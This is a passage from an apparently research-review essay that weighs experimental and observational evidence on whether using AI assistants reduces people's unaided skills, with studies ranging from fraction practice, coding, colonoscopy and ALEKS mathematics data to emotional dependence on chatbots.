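After Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Of the 308 people, 61% said they had used it mainly for direct answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. On the final problems, those who had asked for answers solved 65% and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group's 77% and 7%. The groups had not differed significantly on the pretest.

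Participants chose whether to ask the AI for hints or answers, so the difference in their later results may reflect who they were rather than any harm from getting answers. People who never used the AI solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had received any help. Merely having the AI available is unlikely to have made them better at fractions. They were probably more able or more determined than average, in ways that three easy pretest problems did not reveal. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of people who asked for hints. Liu and colleagues say that these comparisons are not necessarily causal.

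Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings of their participants and sorted those with AI into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
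| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last group handed over as much coding as the first, but its members asked follow-up questions and scored more than twice as high. The last group had only two people and the first had four, so the difference could be luck, or the two could have been unusually curious programmers. Still, it suggests that how much people delegate may be a poor guide, by itself, to how much they learn. People who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it in, but their quiz scores were about the same.

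*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, by Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), tries to measure this difference in use directly. (This Wu is not the lead author of *CollabLLM*.) The researchers gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. Participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The help was a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. One group lost 0.1 of a point per press, another lost 0.18, and a third had no button.

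All three groups improved, but those with cheaper help improved less. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects correctly placed per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This is the randomized part of the study, and the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and none is significant only on a lenient one-sided test at the 10% level. The difference in speed was clearer. In the last phase, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without help.

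Wu, Belem and colleagues then estimated each person's latent skill, an underlying ability that nobody observes directly but that shows up as accuracy and speed. In their model, person $i$ starts with skill $\theta_i$ and ends with $\theta_i + \delta_i$, where

$$\delta_i \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\alpha_0 + \alpha_\theta\,\theta_i + \alpha_{\text{solo}}\,\mathrm{Solo}_i,\ \sigma_\delta\right).$$

$\mathrm{Solo}_i$ is the share of time on each middle-phase puzzle that the person worked before asking for help, averaged across puzzles. It equals 1 for someone who never asked. The coefficient $\alpha_\theta$ accounts for the smaller gains of people who started with more skill, and $\sigma_\delta$ covers variation that the model does not explain.

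The expected gain $\alpha_0$ for a person with average initial skill and an average solo share was 0.668, on a scale where initial skill has a standard deviation of about 1. The coefficient on solo share was 0.125, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.246, which barely excludes zero. Each additional minute spent working alone, out of 20, went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. When the researchers replaced solo share with the number of requests for help, the coefficient was almost exactly zero, so the time people spent thinking before they asked slightly predicted their gain, but how often they asked did not.

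People chose when to press the button, so this is again an association. *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment by the same laboratory. Heavy users of AI did worse than comparable people, and light users did about as well as matched people who used none.

In the puzzle study, Wu, Belem and colleagues also used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last one. On average, the predictions were too high by 0.22 correct objects per minute for people who had asked for help and too low by 0.15 for everyone else. A developer who had only the middle-phase scores would have overrated what the AI users could do alone. Research on predicting unaided scores from transcripts could test whether a detailed record of a conversation, including its pauses, could correct that error.

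Fan separates experiments that randomise the form of help from experiments that randomise only access to it. Bastani and colleagues randomised the form when they assigned classes to an open chatbot or a guided tutor. Liu and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin, randomised only access, so their experiments establish the average effect of access to one particular assistant but only suggest which uses of it were responsible. Even Bastani and colleagues did not randomise how much thinking the students did, since a student can copy down hints without working through them. This gap may not matter much to someone designing a reward, because training changes what the assistant offers, and what the user then does with it is part of the effect.

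### Practice with AI that did not reduce later scores

Some experiments of this kind find no loss. In *Learning with AI Assistance* (Karny, Mayer and colleagues, 2024), 189 people played a game in which they steered a marker around a circle to catch moving objects worth different amounts. A planning program could suggest where to click next. People played two eight-minute blocks, and the researchers switched the suggestions on in neither block, only the first, only the second, or both.

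People who always had suggestions played about 10% better than people who never did. Those who had suggestions only in the first block got worse when the suggestions stopped, but in the second block they scored about the same as people who had never had them. They also tended to do better than complete beginners, though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). If they had left all the thinking to the program, they should have played like beginners. They seem to have learned roughly as much as they would have without suggestions.

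Karny and colleagues suggest that the game depends more on quick perception than on strategy, so there was little thinking to hand over. Players also still had to click the targets themselves, and those with suggestions missed a fair number of the recommended ones. By contrast, people given GPT-5's answer to a fraction problem only had to type it in. With fewer than 50 people in each group, though, Karny and colleagues could have missed a small loss, perhaps one of the size that Liu and colleagues found in Experiment 2.

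Other researchers have found gains. In *Learning not cheating*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found that people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than those who practised alone, with less effort. In a second experiment, the AI group again did better than people who practised alone, but no better than people who were only shown an AI-written letter they could not edit. The AI users apparently learned from seeing a good example, which most of the mathematical models rule out.

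Contractor and Reyes found their gain with ordinary ChatGPT and no special instructions. Their 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students who had had access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not. They had also spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. The AI did some of the drafting, which the test did not cover, and left students more time for the material it did cover. In Bastani and colleagues' classes and Liu and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot could solve the problems for students, and the test required them to solve problems themselves.

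When Contractor and Reyes put their result alongside 22 other estimates from 13 randomised experiments, the average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses often came from settings where AI could do the learner's practice, and gains from those where it acted as a coach. Fan describes an extreme case of coaching, a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 people. Participants practised replying with empathy while the AI only assessed and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures.

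We can infer little about any particular assistant from an average over such different designs, but the average is evidence against the idea that access to AI generally reduces learning. The same chatbot can give one student more time to read and do another student's only important exercise for them. Their finished work may score equally high.

### Duration, accumulation and established skills

Most of these researchers tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effects would last for hours or days. The effects might fade, especially if people were mainly annoyed or out of practice. They might also grow, since in the older memory experiments the better study method showed its advantage only after a delay. Few of the experiments included a delayed test, which is the only way to find out.

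These single-session experiments also don't measure whether losses add up over repeated use. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment used the AI for part of a session that took about 15 minutes, and those in Shen and Tamkin's used it for at most 35 minutes. Multiplying the loss from one session by the number of conversations in a year would be a guess. People might adapt after a few bad experiences without the assistant, or they might rely on it more and more, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

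Bastani and colleagues ran four sessions, but each exam followed practice on that day's topic, and the 17% is an average over the four exams. It is therefore the shortfall by the end of a typical session, whereas Park and colleagues appear to treat it in their forgetting rate as a decline built up over all four.

The experiments also provide little evidence about skills that people have already mastered. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, and the Turkish students were still learning the mathematics in their exams. If the shortfall lasted, it would be a case of never-skilling. Liu and colleagues' adults were closer to having an established skill, but people don't forget how to multiply fractions after 15 minutes of disuse, so their lower scores more likely reflect missed practice or reduced effort. To observe deskilling, researchers need to study people who were already good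 at a task and then relied on an assistant for long enough that their ability could decline.

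## Trials that follow users for weeks or months

A few researchers have followed people for several weeks, long enough for the losses that Liu and colleagues warn of to start accumulating. Some tested what participants could do alone afterwards, while others asked how much they liked the assistant and would miss it. These measures can give different results, because a student may forget what they studied without missing ChatGPT, and people can also dread losing a chatbot that never did any work for them.

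### Students tested after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly divided 120 business students at a Brazilian university into two groups. Each student had two weeks to research an AI topic and prepare a ten-minute talk for a small group of classmates. One group could use ChatGPT however they liked, while the other could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search, but no AI. About 45 days later, Barcaui invited everyone to a session without saying what it was for, and gave those who came a supervised test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The 43 students from the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the 42 from the other group averaged 6.85, a gap of 0.68 standard deviations.

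The ChatGPT students also reported studying less, 3.2 hours against 5.8. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap in test scores shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65, so part of it probably came from students stopping sooner. This may explain the contrast with Contractor and Reyes's students, who spent the time AI saved them on reading, while Barcaui's could spend it on anything. Some of Barcaui's students might accept scoring about a point lower in exchange for studying 2.6 fewer hours.

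Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT students forgot faster, but did not test anyone straight after the talks. The paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%, but the ChatGPT students may have learned less in the first place, which would be closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The test also matched the task poorly. Each student prepared one topic, but the questions covered the whole list evenly, so many may have been about topics a student had heard about only in a classmate's talk, if at all. Nobody checked whether the second group avoided AI, and if some students did use it, the true gap is probably larger.

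### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested people with and without AI three times in a month. They recruited 105 adults in the US and UK and analysed data from the 67 who finished every session and passed attention checks. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, each person first judged alone whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which looked up evidence and argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

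Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. From week 0 to week 4, accuracy on the items that people judged before the chatbot appeared fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance (95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7). Over the same period, accuracy on the new items that people judged just after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points, which is very unlikely to be chance. Nearly all of this decline was in spotting fakes.

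Rani and colleagues suggest that people were tired or still depending on the chatbot just after using it, and partly recovered between sessions. That would be a milder problem than losing a skill. But no group did the same task for a month without AI, as the researchers acknowledge, so people may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. If the items were equally hard, a month of practice with a persuasive and usually correct chatbot did not make people noticeably better at the task.

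The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation. On fake items, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy when participants worked alone afterwards (0.29). A reward for assisted accuracy would therefore penalise guiding questions. However, Rani and colleagues tested many tactics and the second correlation is barely significant, so finding out whether the questions help would require randomising them.

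Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two things that "doing worse without it" can mean. In simplified notation, with $Y$ for accuracy on new claims:

$$\mathrm{ETE} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{later}}(c) - Y_{\text{later}}(k)\right], \qquad \mathrm{TRC} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_{\text{now}}(\text{tool}) - Y_{\text{now}}(\text{no tool})\right]$$

The epistemic transfer effect (ETE) is the difference in later unaided accuracy between people who practised in one way, $c$, and people who practised in another, $k$. The tool-removal cost (TRC) is how much difference having the tool makes at a given moment. A calculator has a high TRC for long division even if its owner's arithmetic has not declined.

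In Trattner's invented example, later accuracy is 70% after practice with AI, 70% after practice alone and 60% after no practice, and AI users' accuracy drops 20 points when the tool is removed. They depend on the tool for their best work, but they have learned as much as people who practised alone. Rani and colleagues' 21-point gain is close to a measure of this kind of drop, and doesn't show whether anyone's skill declined.

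Trattner also reports a trial in which 552 US adults practised on ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict first, another saw evidence and had to judge each claim before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources. After a median of eight days, 474 of them returned and judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI verdict. The evidence-first group did no better than the verdict-first group and may have done worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). The result is inconclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that making people work harder for an answer will teach them more.

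### Liking an assistant and wanting it

The trials of emotional dependence are larger. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it).

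The first version of the paper reported that people using either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The earlier comparison was weak because the voices changed how long people used the chatbot, which meant that voice and text users with equal times were different kinds of people. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice 6.2, so someone who spent five minutes a day was above average for text but below average for the expressive voice.

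Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Because participants chose how much to use it, the extra use may have made them lonelier, or growing loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we also cannot tell whether a month with it was better or worse than a month without it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured liking and wanting separately. Psychologists distinguish the pleasure people get from something from their drive to seek it out, because the drive can persist or grow while the pleasure fades, as in some addictions. The researchers made five versions of one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal activity. The versions ranged from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking",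 which meant warm, humorous and likely to claim its own feelings and experiences. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging. They rated the two about equally helpful.

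Wanting moved in the opposite direction. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended, and these ratings were 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions. Sadness rose over the month for everyone, and faster with those versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions also increased people's intention to seek AI companionship in future by about 6 points. In a separate group who had only one conversation, the version they used made no detectable difference to that intention a month later. After four weeks, participants' emotional and social health was about the same whichever kind of version they had used.

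In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues interpret as a sign of dependency forming. This figure is weak evidence, because wanting rose for 68% of people and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The randomised comparison is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version of the AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more fitted the dependency pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more in every 11.

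Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who collect ratings after single conversations will overestimate how much people go on liking a friendly assistant. But the relationship-seeking versions led by 7 points on average across all twenty conversations and were still ahead at the end. A reward based on all those ratings would therefore have narrowed the gap but still favoured these versions, unless it also penalised growing attachment. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues tested unaided skill, so we don't know whether the people who most want an assistant are also the ones who do worst without it.

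### Dropout, volunteers and short horizons

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, compare controlled trials with two other ways of studying long-term use.

| Method | Advantages | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trials | Random assignment shows what caused a change. Researchers choose the assistant, the topics and the measures. | People drop out, and may act differently when they know that someone is recording them. Most trials last only weeks. |
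| Field studies | They capture natural behaviour by many kinds of user, sometimes over long periods. | Other events may explain a change. Companies hold most of the data, and users may reveal more than they agreed to share. |
| Simulated users | They put nobody at risk and can explore situations that have not happened yet. | Their behaviour becomes unrealistic over long periods and can follow stereotypes. They cannot reveal risks that are absent from their training data. |

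Dropout was 11% in Kirk and colleagues' trial, 29% in Barcaui's, and 36% in Rani and colleagues', where the figure includes people the researchers excluded. Similar numbers of students left each of Barcaui's groups, but those who left one group may have differed from those who left the other. Dropout is still unlikely to explain Barcaui's whole result, because to cancel it, the missing ChatGPT students would have had to score about 2.7 points higher than the missing students from the other group.

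People who volunteer to chat with an AI every day may be keener on it than most, and may confide less if they know researchers will read the conversations. Kirk and colleagues also fixed the number of conversations, so participants could not start using the trial's AI more often. This is a problem because choosing to use an assistant more often is a large part of becoming dependent in ordinary life, and it is how people lose their skill in Huang and Vishnoi's model.

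The longest study that Mitchell and colleagues list lasted 12 weeks, but the concern is about effects over years. Extrapolating from a short trend is not a safe substitute for a longer study. For example, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, sadness at the end of conversations rose by 1.9 points a week, which over a year would span almost the entire 100-point scale.

A short trial can also miss a slow loss. Suppose an assistant lowers an established skill by 0.02 standard deviations a month. By a common rule of thumb, a one-month trial would need about 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the loss. After a year of steady loss, the gap would be 0.24 standard deviations, and 300 people in each group would be enough.

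### Assistants that change during a trial

Assistants change every few months, which would be a problem for a year-long trial. Even short trials are out of date by the time they are published. Barcaui's students used GPT-4 in November 2024, and the paper came out a year later. Participants in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) often took the AI's advice but were no happier for it. They talked to a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Assistants' behaviour changes as well as their ability. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

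In a year-long trial, researchers could keep the assistant on one version, but the result would then describe an assistant that few people still used, and participants would be tempted to use a better one at home. If researchers let the assistant update, a decline in the ninth month could come from nine months of reliance or from a new version that does more of the work. If a better AI can make a safe level of delegation unsafe, as in Huang and Vishnoi's model, a person could do well for six months and then decline after an update, even if the first six months had done no harm. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group willing to avoid AI for a year.

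Random starting dates would help. If some people got the assistant in January and others in September, then by October both groups would be using the same version, one after nine months and the other after one. A difference in unaided skill could not be due to the current version alone, although the first group would also have used older versions. Researchers can also randomise how an assistant behaves instead of who gets access to it, as Kirk and colleagues did with friendliness, and they could do the same with how readily it gives answers. The findings might also apply to later models, but researchers would have to repeat at least part of the trial on those models to be sure.

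## Skill loss observed in workplaces and classrooms

Many people have used AI at work or school for years, much longer than any of the trials lasted, and some institutions were already measuring those people's performance. AI use in these settings was not randomly assigned, so researchers need another way to estimate how people would have performed without it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI tools for colonoscopy analyse the live video and mark possible growths on the screen. Researchers have a rare chance to look for skill loss here because the doctors were experts before the tools arrived, although the tools are not conversational assistants.

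Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not on others, following a schedule. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

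| Period | AI | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), a relative drop of about a fifth. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, though these are rare enough that a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.

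A hospital that compared only the last two rows would conclude that AI raised detection, although both rates are below the original. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of these tools in this way, because the doctors in the control group use AI on other days. A developer could make the same mistake by comparing current chatbot users' work with and without the chatbot.

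The last row also gives reason to doubt that AI caused the fall. Detection with AI was no better than it had been before the tool arrived, yet a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that such tools raise detection by about 8 points. Something else, such as a change in the patients, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. But the comparison does not rule out AI as the cause, because doctors who had come to rely on the tool might have searched less carefully whether or not they were using it.

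The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The true increase in workload was probably smaller, because these figures leave out the screening examinations done before the suspension. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have left doctors more tired or with less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which would have helped to test this explanation.

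The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but their median age was three years lower, and younger people have far fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex and age (odds ratio 0.69), but they adjusted only for whether patients were under 60. They also did not know why 37% of patients had come for an examination. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for unrecorded reasons.

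The fall was also very uneven. Detection dropped from 39.7% to 27.6% at one centre and only from 21.7% to 20.9% at another. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why detection fell most at the best centre, but it would explain the average fall only if autumn results were unusually high across the centres as a group. Five female doctors, who did about a quarter of the later unaided examinations, account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. The 2.9-point decline among the 14 male doctors could be due to chance.

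Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and these doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it. Such a change would still be bad for patients examined without AI, but it would not be deskilling through disuse, and it might be easy to reverse.

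In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skill. A doctor who trusts the tool to spot growths can pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

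### Later colonoscopy studies

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

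| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. Once it was removed, their results were about the same as before they used it, after adjustment for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03). The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage.

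This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of the size reported in Poland. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points. AI had not detectably helped them, so they may never have relied on it. Doctors could also have become worse at spotting polyps smaller than 5 mm without affecting the results. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and third phases, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

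Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any lapse may therefore disappear once people know they have to work without it.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital where half of the colonoscopy rooms had AI. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to the same number examined without it, and found no decline in unaided detection over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before AI arrived seemed to get better at finding them without its help, though three years of ordinary experience could have produced that improvement. The matched groups also differed in ways the researchers had not measured. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group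 without AI and 16 in the group with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues attribute this difference mostly to differences between the patients, and say that studies of deskilling in colonoscopy vary too much for a definite conclusion.

Some evidence even points against never-skilling. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later work of six doctors, some of whom had trained with AI. Those who had trained with it had a detection rate 5.3 points higher than those who had not. They also spent slightly longer examining each patient, which may be a useful habit they learned from the tool. With only six doctors, though, individual talent could explain the difference.

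*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The colonoscopy research makes a temporary lapse in attention more plausible than a lasting loss of skill.

### Mathematics practice after ChatGPT

The largest body of data comes from students. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, from 2015 to 2025. They could not see who used AI, so they compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer in seconds, but a graph problem has little to paste because the student has to read a plot and manipulate it on the screen.

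If students had simply become faster, or the platform had changed, times should have changed for both kinds of problem. If students were using chatbots, times should have fallen mainly for word problems, and only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers estimated this difference with the equation

$$\bar{Y}_{jq} = \delta_j + \tau_q + \beta\,(W_j \times T_q) + u_{jq}.$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{jq}$ is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic $j$ in calendar quarter $q$. $\delta_j$ accounts for some topics always taking longer, and $\tau_q$ accounts for anything that affected all topics in a given quarter. $W_j$ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, $T_q$ is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release, and $u_{jq}$ is the residual. The coefficient $\beta$ is the extra change in log time per quarter for word problems relative to graph problems, and the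 total extra change after eleven quarters, as a proportion, is $e^{11\beta} - 1$.

| Students | Change in time on word problems, relative to graph problems, after eleven quarters |
|---|---|
| Grade 5 | −1.3% (indistinguishable from zero) |
| Middle school | −9.0% |
| High school | −31.3% |
| College | −26.9% |

These percentages give the size of the gap at the end of the period, after it had grown steadily. When the researchers instead fitted a single drop, which averages over the whole period, they got about 10% for college students and 14% for high school students. Before ChatGPT, older students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so that trend cannot explain the fall. The pattern by age also fits chatbot use, since older students do more of their work unsupervised.

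Students might still have become quicker at word problems because their skills improved, for example by learning better methods from a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues tested this with a version of ALEKS that more than 400 US colleges use to place new students in mathematics courses. Some students take this test under supervision and others do not. Such an improvement should appear in both settings, but only the unsupervised students became faster at word problems relative to graph problems.

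The researchers measured knowledge with the same placement test, which students typically take once before practising on the platform and again afterwards. ALEKS normally adapts its questions to each student, which would distort a comparison over time, so the researchers used only the second-test questions that ALEKS had assigned at random.

| Placement test | Change in time on word problems | Change in odds of a correct answer |
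|---|---|---|
| Supervised | None | −25% |
| Unsupervised | −11.6% | +85% |

Both columns compare word problems with graph problems after eleven quarters. A 25% fall in odds is smaller than a 25-point fall in marks. For example, it would lower a student's chance of answering a word problem correctly from 60% to 53%.

The estimate for supervised knowledge is much less certain than the one for study time. It is based on 6,698 answers, compared with millions for study time, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% fall in odds to a 44% fall. If the change is modeled as a single drop instead of a steady decline, the estimated fall is 18%, which narrowly misses statistical significance. The data also start in mid-2020, so the period before ChatGPT consists mostly of pandemic years.

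Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the opposite results in supervised and unsupervised tests rule out the alternative explanations. The results are good evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests. But AI use would raise unsupervised scores whatever had happened to students' knowledge, so it does not explain why supervised scores fell. A general decline in reading ability, for example, would also make word problems harder relative to graph problems, though it would probably make students slower too, and supervised students' times did not change. The study-time and placement data also cover different students, so nobody has shown that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later did badly.

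The findings fit Bastani and colleagues' experiment with an open chatbot. That experiment is stronger evidence about cause, but the ALEKS data suggest that something similar has happened in students' ordinary study, where researchers did not provide a chatbot.

Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The company has an interest in how outside chatbots affect learning on its platform, so an independent replication would be valuable.

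### Pilots and accountants

People worried about automation eroding skill long before chatbots. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and noticing failed instruments.

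The study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show how much skill the pilots had lost. It does suggest that a single score for unaided performance could hide a decline in judgement if physical skills hold up. Chatbots mostly take over the thinking part of a task, so the pilots' retained physical skills offer little reassurance about chatbot users.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a closer parallel to office work. A research team that included Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied accountants who had relied for more than a decade on an automated system that did not use AI. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This was an unplanned version of the experiments that remove an assistant, but it followed years of reliance instead of minutes. A chatbot outage can also serve as an unplanned experiment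 of this kind.

### Surveys of effort and worry

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking. In a 2026 survey of US health-care workers, reported by Lenharo, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

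Reports of less effort are weak evidence of skill loss, because people may be saving effort on work they already know how to do, or putting it into something more useful, as Contractor and Reyes's students did. Worry is even weaker evidence, since a physician who has never used AI can worry about deskilling after reading about the Polish study.

People can also fail to notice a loss or to admit what caused it. The students who used Bastani and colleagues' open chatbot did not notice theirs. In earlier research cited by Rismanchian and colleagues, more than half of the undergraduates whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. Surveys of high-school students found little change in self-reported cheating after ChatGPT's release, but over the same years, high-school students in the ALEKS records spent less and less time on problems a chatbot could answer.

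## Which lost skills matter

Experiments can measure how much skill people lose, but not whether the loss is a harm. A more precise test of Barcaui's students, for example, would not settle whether the study time they saved was worth a lower score. A developer who wants a reward to count later skill needs argument as well as data to decide what each skill is worth, which is the weight $L$ in the ten-session example.

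### The case for letting skills go

People have given up many skills with little apparent harm. Most adults do their arithmetic on a phone and follow satellite navigation instead of reading a map. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, using something outside the head to reduce mental work. New Scientist traces worries about it back at least as far as Socrates. Some of these worries have a basis. *Mindware*, an article on critical thinking, cites a study that found negative effects of habitual GPS use. But few drivers seem to consider this a reason to go back to paper maps. Similarly, Trattner says that calculators can be valuable without teaching anyone arithmetic.

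Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, make the bolder argument that a tool can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players have to decide whether a falling shape will fit into a gap. Rotating the shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players rotate it on the screen partly to find out whether it fits. Everyone would call this process thinking if it happened inside the head, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call it something else just because it happens on a screen.

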